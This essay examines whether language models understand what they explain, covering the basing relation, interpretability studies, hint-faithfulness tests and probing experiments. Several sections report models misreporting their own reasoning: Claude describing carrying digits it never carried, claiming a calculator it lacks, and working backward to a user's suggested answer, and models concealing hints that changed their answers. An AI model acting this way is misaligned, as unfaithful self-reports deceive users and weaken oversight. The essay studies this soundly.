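Linguists have long distinguished a person's competence, what she knows of her language, from her performance, what she says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses her way in a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should make the same allowance for machines and place both under similar constraints. Applying this point to language models, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf think it is a form of bias towards humans to conclude from a model's failure that it lacks an ability, without first asking whether something else caused the failure.

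A model that explains a concept correctly might still fail to apply it because it loses track of earlier information, misreads the required format, or makes a slip during a long procedure. Models also receive text as tokens, not sounds, which makes counting syllables and finding rhymes harder for them than for a person who can say the words aloud.

But if any failure can count as a failure of performance, nothing could show that a model lacks competence. Defenders of the reply therefore need to identify the obstacle, remove it, and see whether the model succeeds.

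In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested small models on questions about what people believe. A question might describe a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone off. The model has to say whether she knows the milk is off, and then whether she will buy it or complain. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what people knew or felt, but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

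When the researchers reminded the model of the person's state of mind, its score on predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using information that the model could state correctly when asked. This only partly supports the reply, because the model still got more than a third of the predictions wrong. In another test, the researchers showed the model worked examples, and its predictions of behaviour improved while its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable got worse. Saxena and colleagues also caution that improvement after help doesn't prove that the model had the required knowledge all along.

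Among the other studies, the reply is strongest for those on rhymes, syllables and constructing games, where a model could know exactly what it had to produce and still fail to produce it. GPT-4o could tell that its own lines didn't rhyme, just as a person can hear that she is singing out of tune. The reply also applies to many of the errors in the grid puzzles. It works less well for Gemma 2, which had already done the hard part and only had to name a button. Even if we call its reluctance to try new buttons a performance problem, an agent with that reluctance will play badly.

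Claude's shelves were empty even though it had the relevant facts and could place an order without difficulty. It drew the wrong conclusion about what it was explaining.

Even where the reply succeeds, it shows that the model is competent, not that its explanations are useful. People want explanations partly as a sign that an agent will cope on its own. A model that needs a reminder before it can apply what it has said still depends on someone who knows when to give one.

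### Letting the model run its program

Many models can now run code, which removes one obstacle to applying what they explain. In the experiment with 20 puzzles, Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.4's programs on up to 10,000 further grids, and none of the programs that had passed the original test failed. GPT-5.4's own answers were less reliable. When it repeated the other tasks on the same puzzles, 92% of its sets of judgements and 84% of the pairs it invented were correct.

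A model that ran its program before answering would avoid most of those slips. To judge a pair, it would run the program on the first grid and compare the result with the second. To invent a pair, it would choose one grid and run the program to produce the other. The stated rule would then produce the answer, so the answer could hardly contradict the rule. In ordinary text, by contrast, it remains unclear whether a model's stated belief guides what it does.

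Running the code would also make success at all five uses depend mostly on whether the program was correct. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program 74% of the time but succeeded at all five uses 47% of the time. On the new puzzles, the best model, Claude, wrote a correct program only 25% of the time. About 85% of the failed programs ran but carried out the wrong rule. A model could catch some of these mistakes by testing its program on the puzzle's examples, but it would miss programs that fit every example and fail on the next grid.

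The same limit applies outside puzzles. Claude could have written a program to forecast its stock, and the program would have added up the deliveries correctly. But if Claude had written it to count the units stuck at the port as arriving on time, the program's recommendation would still have left the shelves empty.

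## Whether the explanation guides the action

When a model writes a program and runs it, the rule it stated produces its answer. Nothing guarantees this connection when an agent explains itself in ordinary words. Suppose a mechanic always starts by fitting a new thermostat because the part is cheap. She fits one in an overheated car, and the engine runs cool. When the customer asks why it overheated, she looks at the old thermostat, sees that it had stuck shut, and explains how that stopped the coolant. Both the repair and the explanation are right, but the explanation had no influence on the repair, and she would start with the thermostat again if the next car had a broken water pump.

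Philosophers call the missing connection the *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it for beliefs as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. Someone can have a good reason for a belief and still hold it for a bad one. The same is true of actions. A stuck thermostat is a good reason to fit a new one, but it wasn't the mechanic's reason. Her case is a counterexample to step 4 of the inference, which attributes correct explanation and effective action to the same grasp of the matter.

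### Three accounts of basing

On a *causal* account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. A reason can do this by sustaining the belief now, even if it did not originally produce it.

A *counterfactual* account also considers what would have happened in other circumstances. In Marshall Swain's version, a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it, or would have caused it had the actual causes been absent. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a related dispositional account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason.

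On a *doxastic* account (from the Greek for belief), it is enough that the person takes the reason to be a good one for her belief. Bondy also lists an account that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked. This would be a poor way to judge a chatbot, since a chatbot almost always offers some defence of its answer.

### The superstitious lawyer and the spilled tea

These accounts differ on an example that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. The evidence shows that a man committed seven gruesome murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. His lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and after reading them becomes convinced that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves his client innocent of that murder. But the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one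 killer was responsible for all eight. The argument alone could not overcome that wish, and he still believes his client is innocent of the eighth only because of his faith in the cards.

Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. A doxastic account supports Lehrer, because the lawyer recognises the argument as a good one. Swain's account also supports him. If the cards had played no part and the lawyer had still believed in his client's innocence, his wish to believe the opposite could not have been in the way, and without that obstacle the argument would have convinced him. On a simple causal account, however, the argument is not the basis of the lawyer's belief, because it does nothing to produce or sustain it. Alvin Goldman took this side, saying that if the cards alone fix the lawyer's belief, it seems wrong to say that he knows.

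The dispute matters less to the jury than to the lawyer's next client. The jury can check the argument and accept it, whatever convinced the lawyer. The next client wants to know whether the lawyer will reach the right conclusion again, and a lawyer who relies on the cards will be wrong whenever the cards are. A language model's user may be in either position. How the model reached its answer makes no difference if she only wants a sound explanation that she can check, but to rely on its next answer without checking, she needs a causal connection between the explanation and the answer.

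But an explanation can cause an action without guiding it. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for it. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. An explanation could lead to a successful repair in the same accidental way. The mechanic might talk about the thermostat for so long that the parts shop closes, and then fit a new thermostat only because it is the one part she has.

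Kevin McCain tries to exclude such cases by counting only direct causes. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief *because* the person believes that it supports the belief. On Ye's account, the man's belief about his leg isn't based on seeing Sylvia, since he doesn't think that seeing her is evidence of a scald. Similarly, if a model's written explanation changes its choice, the change should fit the explanation's content, and not come merely from the explanation's length or from a word that happens to appear in it.

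### Chacón Sartori's five profiles

Chacón Sartori sets three conditions for understanding: the agent's reasoning must be coherent, its explanations must be grounded, and its actions must result from those explanations through a reliable connection (basing). He calls the combination *integrated justification* and lists five profiles.

| Profile | Coherence | Grounding | Basing | His description |
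|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Integrated competence |
| Models choosing compiler hints | Yes | No | No | Competent confabulation |
| Models choosing training settings | Yes | Yes | No | Impotent diagnosis |
| Tacit expertise | No | No | Yes | Expert who cannot explain |
| Brute success | No | No | No | Random or rote action |

Requiring that an agent base its actions on its explanations improves on judging its successes and explanations separately, because it excludes the mechanic with the cheap thermostats. But the two success rates don't measure whether a model meets this requirement, because neither shows why the model chose an action.

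He infers that the actions in the compiler task were not based on the explanations, because the actions succeeded even though the explanations were wrong. But an action based on a false explanation can still succeed. People once drained marshes because they believed that bad air from the marshes caused malaria, and draining could work because it removed the places where mosquitoes bred. Claude may likewise have vectorised a loop because it expected fewer cache misses, and been wrong about the cache.

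His table has no place for an agent that acts on a coherent but false explanation. This is a serious omission, because acting on such an explanation is one of the most common ways intelligent people go wrong. The model that left its shelves empty after reasoning that enough stock was already on its way also fits this description. His evidence from the task with training settings is no stronger, because a remedy can follow from the diagnosis and still fail.

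He also argues from the runs in which models saw a longer history of results and did no better. He says that if their choices rested on accumulated evidence, more feedback should have improved them. But an agent can take account of evidence and still misread it. If the longer history did change how often the models succeeded on particular programs, it must have influenced their choices.

The tacit expert raises a different problem, because Chacón Sartori defines basing as acting *from* an explanation but credits it to a craftsman who has no explanation to act from. He says that her actions flow reliably from her experience, which is a different relation. The models may have that relation too, since he attributes their success with compiler hints to sound rules of thumb from training. On his own account of the compiler task, language models look more like a craftsman who adds invented explanations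 than like the "anti-craftsman" he calls them, which has explanations but no tacit grounding.

He could solve this by requiring that an action come from the agent's *grasp* of the matter, whether or not she can state it. Philosophers already allow reasons that a person can't report. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, a survey by Keith Korcz, describes people in a bar who come to believe that it sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they never notice. If they respond to such messages reliably, Korcz suggests, we might plausibly say they know it, and their belief then has a basis they are unaware of. The cabinetmaker who can predict how a different cut would warp would pass the revised test. He would also count as grounded, because his predictions match how wood behaves, so the table would need to change there too.

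Chacón Sartori cites a later paper by Korcz for the basing relation, but its account is broader than his argument needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korcz holds that a reason can be the basis of a belief either by causing it or through the person's recognition that it is a good reason, if that recognition arises properly from the reason and the belief. The second option is meant partly to count Lehrer's lawyer as basing his belief on the argument. An agent whose explanation had no effect on what it did might also qualify this way, so Chacón Sartori has to require causation to exclude it.

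Understanding why something happens does not always require acting on an explanation. An astronomer can understand why a star exploded without being able to do anything about it. But it would be strange if her explanation did not influence her other conclusions, such as what the debris should contain. The third condition is more plausible if it covers such conclusions as well as interventions.

### Changing the explanation

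A direct test of basing would change the explanation and see whether the action changes. In the compiler task, researchers could stop the model after it has written its hypothesis, replace "reduce cache misses" with "reduce wrongly predicted branches", and let it continue. The effect of the explanation is then

P(vectorise | original hypothesis) − P(vectorise | replaced hypothesis).

Suppose the model vectorises in 80 runs out of 100 with its own hypothesis. If it still does so in 78 runs with the replacement, the effect is 0.02, and the hypothesis has little influence on what the model does. If it does so in 15, the effect is 0.65.

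Researchers have done something similar with *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and others cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

However, changing the words of an explanation can miss a connection between the explanation and the action. A good mechanic would still fit the right part if a passing lorry drowned out her explanation, because she acts on what she understands. Similarly, the same internal state might produce both a model's explanation and its choice, even if the explanation has no effect on the choice. Researchers have to change that internal state to find out.

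A reason that the mechanic discovers after finishing a repair can't have guided it, although a belief can gain a new basis later because it lasts. But an explanation she gives afterwards may also describe a reason she had all along. The order of events in a conversation doesn't show whether she had the reason during the repair or discovered it later.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question had not mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the researchers found that features for it (patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable subject) were active inside the model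 before it answered. When they suppressed these features, Claude's most likely suggestion became a loss of appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented internally, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

Claude gave this explanation after its answer, but the diagnosis it named had helped produce the answer. This is a single textbook case, and the researchers traced only part of the model's processing. It is still better evidence of basing than any success rate, because when they intervened on the diagnosis, the advice changed to match.

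### How Claude added 36 and 59

The same researchers found the opposite when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers traced two parallel routes inside the model. One estimated the total, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using a stored fact, like an entry in a memorised addition table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Claude then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This works only if the estimate is within about five of the true total, because otherwise 85 or 105 would fit better.

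This procedure never carries a one, so Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false. The account is still a good explanation of why the sum is 95. The case is therefore evidence that models can misreport their own processes, but not that they explain the world wrongly or that Claude doesn't understand addition.

The gap may exist because Claude learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, mostly by carrying the one, but learned to add through training that rewarded right answers without specifying a method. The researchers found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude predicted the end of an astronomical measurement or the year of a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9 in one citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So Claude's account of how it adds leaves out a skill it uses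 widely, much as fielders can't report the angle that guides them to a ball.

Claude also had to give its answer in one word before explaining it. If it had written the sum out first, it could have used each written digit in the next step, and it might really have carried. In another example, the researchers found that Claude's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched what they traced inside it. But when finding the cosine of 23,423, which is too hard for it to calculate directly, it once claimed to use a calculator that it didn't have. When a user suggested an answer to a problem of that kind, it chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The same model can therefore report its working accurately for some calculations and invent it for others.

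### Hints that models don't mention

Tracing a model's internal routes takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a simpler test. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint in the cases where it changed the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others did this with six kinds of hint. Young reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

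Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions from examinations and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints influenced 10,276 of the answers given with a hint, or about 29%. The models acknowledged hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to agree with someone (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

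A keyword search also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their written reasoning, but in only about 28.6% in their answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The figures don't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But the difference still matters to users who see only the answer.

These rates also depend on the method used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young compared three automatic methods for classifying the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more than by chance.

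When a model changes its answer because of a hint that it never mentions, the reasoning it wrote may still have influenced the answer. Similarly, Lehrer's lawyer could have gone looking for an argument because of the cards, then found the argument so convincing that he no longer needed them. He could truthfully say that the argument now sustains his belief, but he would be leaving out the important fact that different cards would have sent him looking for a different argument.

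*Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hint could lead the model to accept reasoning it would otherwise reject as illogical, slightly bias many steps, or affect only how the model frames the question at the start or weighs the evidence at the end. Resampling can help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers stop the model at different points in its reasoning, let it continue many times from each point, and record how often it reaches each answer. If the hinted answer becomes much more common after a particular sentence, that sentence probably carried some of the hint's influence, and the written reasoning was guiding the answer.

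*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on similar grounds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against checks that only look for words, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. In its tests, each hint was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion and named an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked.

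With hints like these, one answer can fail in both ways. If the model was right at first and switched to the professor's wrong option, any argument it gives for that option must also be wrong about the subject. If it was wrong at first and the hint happened to be correct, its argument may be sound and fail only by not mentioning the professor. Measuring how often models acknowledge the hint doesn't separate these cases, so researchers would also have to grade the arguments.

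### Estimates, statements and moves in games

Games let researchers compare a model's internal representations with its statements and actions. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games. In the simplest, two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose A or B, and a table in the prompt shows how many points each combination is worth. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from past rounds.

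Suppose the model earns 9 points for playing A if its opponent plays A, and 2 if its opponent plays B. For playing B, it earns 4 points if its opponent plays A, and 6 if its opponent plays B. If the model expects its opponent to play A 30% of the time, A is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 points on average, and B is worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4. A player acting on that estimate should choose B.

To find the internal estimate, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before the model moves. They also asked the model to state its estimate in words. They tested five hidden facts across the three games, including an opponent's card in a form of poker. The probes were more accurate than the models' statements for four of the five. For the fifth, a secret word, the researchers had to use a different and probably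 weaker method of reading the internal state.

Choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure exaggerates the problem because it counts even the smallest gain, and a model that only split its choices between the options would lose a little every time. The size of the gain is more informative. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance. If random play earned 5 points a round and perfect play earned 7, Llama would earn about 5.7, and acting on the probe's estimate would earn about 6.95.

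It isn't clear that the model believed what the probe found. In this game, the opponent's strategy is close to a count of its past moves, and a formula trained on the raw record of the game did almost as well as the probe. A person holding the score sheet has that information too, whether or not she has thought about it. Sobotka and colleagues accept that what they call "beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense. This difficulty doesn't arise for the estimates the models stated about the opponent, and the models also earned less than they would have by acting on those.

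Some of that may have been caution. The prompt warned that players might change their strategies, although the opponents never did, so a model had some reason not to rely on past moves. It also told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they couldn't work anything out in writing. But caution can't explain their preference for the letter A. They often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but were much less likely to choose B when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference was for the letter itself.

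The researchers then tested more directly whether the model bases its moves on its estimate of the opponent, by changing that estimate inside the model. They pushed its internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent, and checked whether its moves became more like those it would make against such an opponent. In the simple game, the moves shifted this way in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss was barely above chance. The estimate therefore has a weak influence on the move, at least along the direction the researchers pushed. The model may also use a richer representation of its opponent, and changing one part of it might not be enough to change the move.

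Writing the estimate into the prompt had a much stronger effect on the models' moves and partly corrected their preference for A, but it didn't consistently earn them more points. In another version of the game, the larger models chose the best reply more often when the opponent's type was hardest to read from the models' internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models were responding directly to past moves and payoffs, without first working out the opponent's type. Similarly, the managers ran the sugar factory well without discovering its equation.

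Newer models may act more consistently with their estimates. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between estimate and action largely closed in games with two options but reopened in games with three.

### Models that report the weights behind their choices

Models can also describe what guides them with some accuracy. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One of these was Macbeth, who was always shopping for a condo. Every pair of options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight *w* between −100 and +100. The agent prefers whichever option has the higher score,

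w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each *x* is the option's value on one attribute. The models saw 50 choices for each agent but never the weights.

The researchers had the trained models make 5,000 new choices and used those choices to calculate how much weight the models actually gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they gave each one. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

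This design rules out the two easiest ways to report the weights without self-knowledge. A model could not rely on general knowledge about what people want in a condo, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The original models, before the training, produced reports that correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights. A trained model also could not look back at its choices, because it had made them in other conversations.

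Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about choices for which the researchers had instilled no weights, so the models had not merely learned to repeat the weights instilled earlier.

It remains unclear how the models do this, and the researchers don't claim that the models look inward. They discuss earlier work by Betley and others, who trained models to take or avoid risks and found that the models could describe their new tendency. Perhaps the training that made a model seek risks also made it describe itself as a risk-seeker. The description would then be accurate but not based on anything the model had observed in itself. Accuracy is enough for many purposes, but such a description might become inaccurate if later training changed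 only the behaviour.

We can judge a self-explanation by how well it helps an observer predict what the agent will do next. Suppose that for each agent the reported weights correlate 0.54 with the actual ones, and that the options differ equally and independently in all five attributes. An observer who chose by the reported weights would match the model's choice about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a correlation of 0.75, she would match it about 77% of the time. These are rough calculations from the published correlations, but they suggest that the reports would be useful but far from a substitute for watching what the model does.

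Models may also have an advantage over observers. In 2024, Binder and others trained models to predict their own responses, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. A model might do this by privately working out its response and then describing it, as a person can predict her answer to a sum by doing the sum, without needing to know how she adds.

Claude described the individual steps of its addition incorrectly, whereas the condo reports cover only how much each attribute mattered. A model may be able to report those weights without any access to the individual steps. The condo reports also don't explain anything about the world, because the researchers picked Macbeth's preferences at random rather than basing them on facts about condos. A model could describe its weights accurately and still be wrong about why a building is damp.

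## Other evidence for attributing understanding to a model

Someone who wants to know whether a model understands why a building is damp can do more than read its explanation. She can ask the model what would happen if one thing about the building changed, or give it a different problem that depends on the same causes. If she has access to the model's internal activity, she can also look for what produces its answers.

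### Asking what would happen

In a 2024 paper that *Technological Understanding* (2025) cites, Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt proposed working towards a benchmark of scientific understanding for both humans and machines. Woodward's question, "What if things had been different?", is well suited to generating items for such a benchmark. The tester changes one factor, asks the model to predict the result, and then checks the prediction against a measurement or simulation.

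Suppose a model has explained that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit, and a tester asks what would happen if the Sun's mass suddenly doubled. If we treat the Earth's present orbit as a circle, the Earth would swing in to a third of its present distance from the Sun and back out again, and a year would last about 141 days. A model that understands its own explanation should at least predict that the Earth would come closer and the year would get shorter. The tester should also ask about doubling the Earth's mass instead. That would hardly change the orbit, because the Sun would pull on the Earth with twice the force, but the Earth would also need twice the force to accelerate at the same rate.

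*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) proposes a similar test, in which an artificial agent has scientific understanding if it can recognise the characteristic qualitative consequences of a theory without exact computation, and use them in a new context. Ruling out exact computation is useful for testing agents with tools, since an agent could correctly simulate the heavier Sun without being able to predict the result.

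The same paper also counts an agent as understanding if it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. This test is too generous, because a good physics textbook gives many readers an understanding of gravity without having any itself. The test would be harder to pass if the expert could ask questions whose answers aren't in any textbook.

Memorised answers or exploitable patterns in the questions can spoil such a test. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, nearly matched people on a test of reasoning about arguments by relying on spurious correlations in the data that people taking such tests typically don't notice. If the right answer to most of a tester's questions were "it would increase", a model could score well by learning to give only that answer, so she should include increases, decreases and cases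 of no change in equal numbers.

A correct prediction can also come from a false theory. Someone who thought that the Sun held the planets by magnetism might expect a larger Sun to pull the Earth closer, so the tester also needs questions whose answers would differ under gravity and magnetism.

### From orbits to forces

Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's laws explained those shapes and could also be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had learned to predict orbits could take the same step from prediction to underlying laws.

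They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should have needed little more data than that 1%, but this model predicted the remaining forces poorly.

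They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit data, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

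The five formulas don't necessarily mean that the model used five laws. If its predictions were bad, the search would fit the errors differently in each sample. The comparison was also uneven. A planet's path depends very little on its mass, so doubling the Earth's mass would hardly change its orbit. The orbit model therefore had to predict a force that depends on a mass it could barely infer, while the comparison model had the mass. But a planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, so a model that used Newton's law should still have predicted correctly how the force weakens with distance.

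Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were close together in space. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover a coordinate from the model's representation of its bin with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Such an imprecise representation would make it hard for the model to calculate distances, let alone forces.

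They then trained models directly on coordinates and varied how many past positions each model received. With 100 past positions, a probe of the model's internal activity recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two, the probe recovered the force better than the dimensions, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999.

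A little mechanics explains why two positions might have this effect. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model given only the current and previous positions has to supply the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. But by the same equation, the force is nearly a simple combination of the previous, current and next positions, so a probe might find it in a model that represents all three accurately, even if the model never calculates force as a separate step. All the orbits were also around the same sun, so the result doesn't show that the model would work for a heavier one.

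The models that were given more of the past predicted orbits more accurately but represented force less well, so anyone choosing a model by its predictions would have picked one with a poorer representation of force. The models in both studies were given only positions, so we can't infer from their failures how a chatbot trained on text about Newton would do. But the failures are good evidence that a model can predict something extremely well without representing what causes it.

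### Three levels of understanding inside a model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that understanding consists largely in seeing connections, and that researchers can find such connections inside models. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge, so the feature also influenced what Claude wrote.

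*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can keep track of facts that change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Players flip each other's discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square. Researchers could still read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity. When they changed the colour of a disc in that internal representation, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

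*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that produces them all. The clearest example is a small network that learned a kind of arithmetic.

### How a network adds 55 and 71

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a clock that has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. Nanda and others trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, without giving it the rule.

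The network first memorised its training examples. It got nearly all of them right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a sudden change *grokking*.

To find out what had changed, the researchers disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that a general procedure had formed alongside the memorised answers while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The training penalised large internal weights, so keeping thousands of separate answers as well as the procedure increased the penalty. Accuracy on new pairs rose as training removed the memorised answers. A tester who looked only at the network's answers just before that rise would have missed the general procedure.

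The procedure treats each number as a rotation. One step on the clock is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, so 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 13 steps (41.4 degrees). The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

It represents each rotation by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the standard formulas for adding angles:

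cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score. In simplified form, the score is the cosine of the angle that remains after turning back by *c* steps. For 13, no angle remains and the score is 1. For 14, the remaining angle is only 3.19 degrees and the score is 0.998, so a slight error could make the network output 14.

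The network avoids this by doing the same sum on several circles at once, with larger steps on some than on others. If each step is *k* times as large, the score for *c* is

cos(360° × *k* × (55 + 71 − *c*) / 113).

The table uses three values of *k*, chosen here for illustration. Nanda's network used five.

| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
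| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | −0.935 | 0.506 |
| 22 | 0.877 | −0.834 | 0.994 | 1.037 |

A wrong answer can come close on one circle, as 14 and 22 both do, but only 13 scores 1 on all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz think this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies thousands of facts under a true principle and applies that principle to new cases. If they are right, the network understands modular addition even though it can only output a number and so cannot explain anything. On Hills's account, its inability to explain would be enough for it to fall short. The network also cannot take in a question about a clock with 100 hours, so on Woodward's account its understanding is at best very narrow.

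### Structures that a model has but doesn't use

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. Someone with the right background knowledge could work out from its numbers where the jet streams are, but we wouldn't say the climate model understands them. A sceptic could likewise say that Othello-GPT doesn't understand the board, even if we can work out the board's state from the model's activations.

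They reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form, that the arrangement of its representations resembles the layout of the squares, and that changing the representations changes its moves. The last reply is the strongest. The method of analysis may produce some of the resemblance, because the original researchers found a weaker version of it even in randomly transformed records of moves. But if the model didn't use its representation of a disc, it would be much harder to explain why editing that representation leads to moves that are legal only on the edited board.

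But a model may use a representation for one purpose and not for another. Vafa and colleagues trained several models on Othello and then gave them new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more discs. The models seemed to rely more on which moves were legal than on the full position. When the researchers trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

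Even when a model has a good mechanism for a task, other mechanisms can override it. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but implausible content still interferes with the models' logic. They are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than a valid one about apples being fruit.

Removing parts of a model can help separate its mechanisms. Merullo and others removed components that matter only for particular inputs. This suppressed recitation of memorised text and answers to questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning. If a model could still give an explanation after such a removal, that would be some evidence that it hadn't simply recited the explanation.

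### What one learned structure supports

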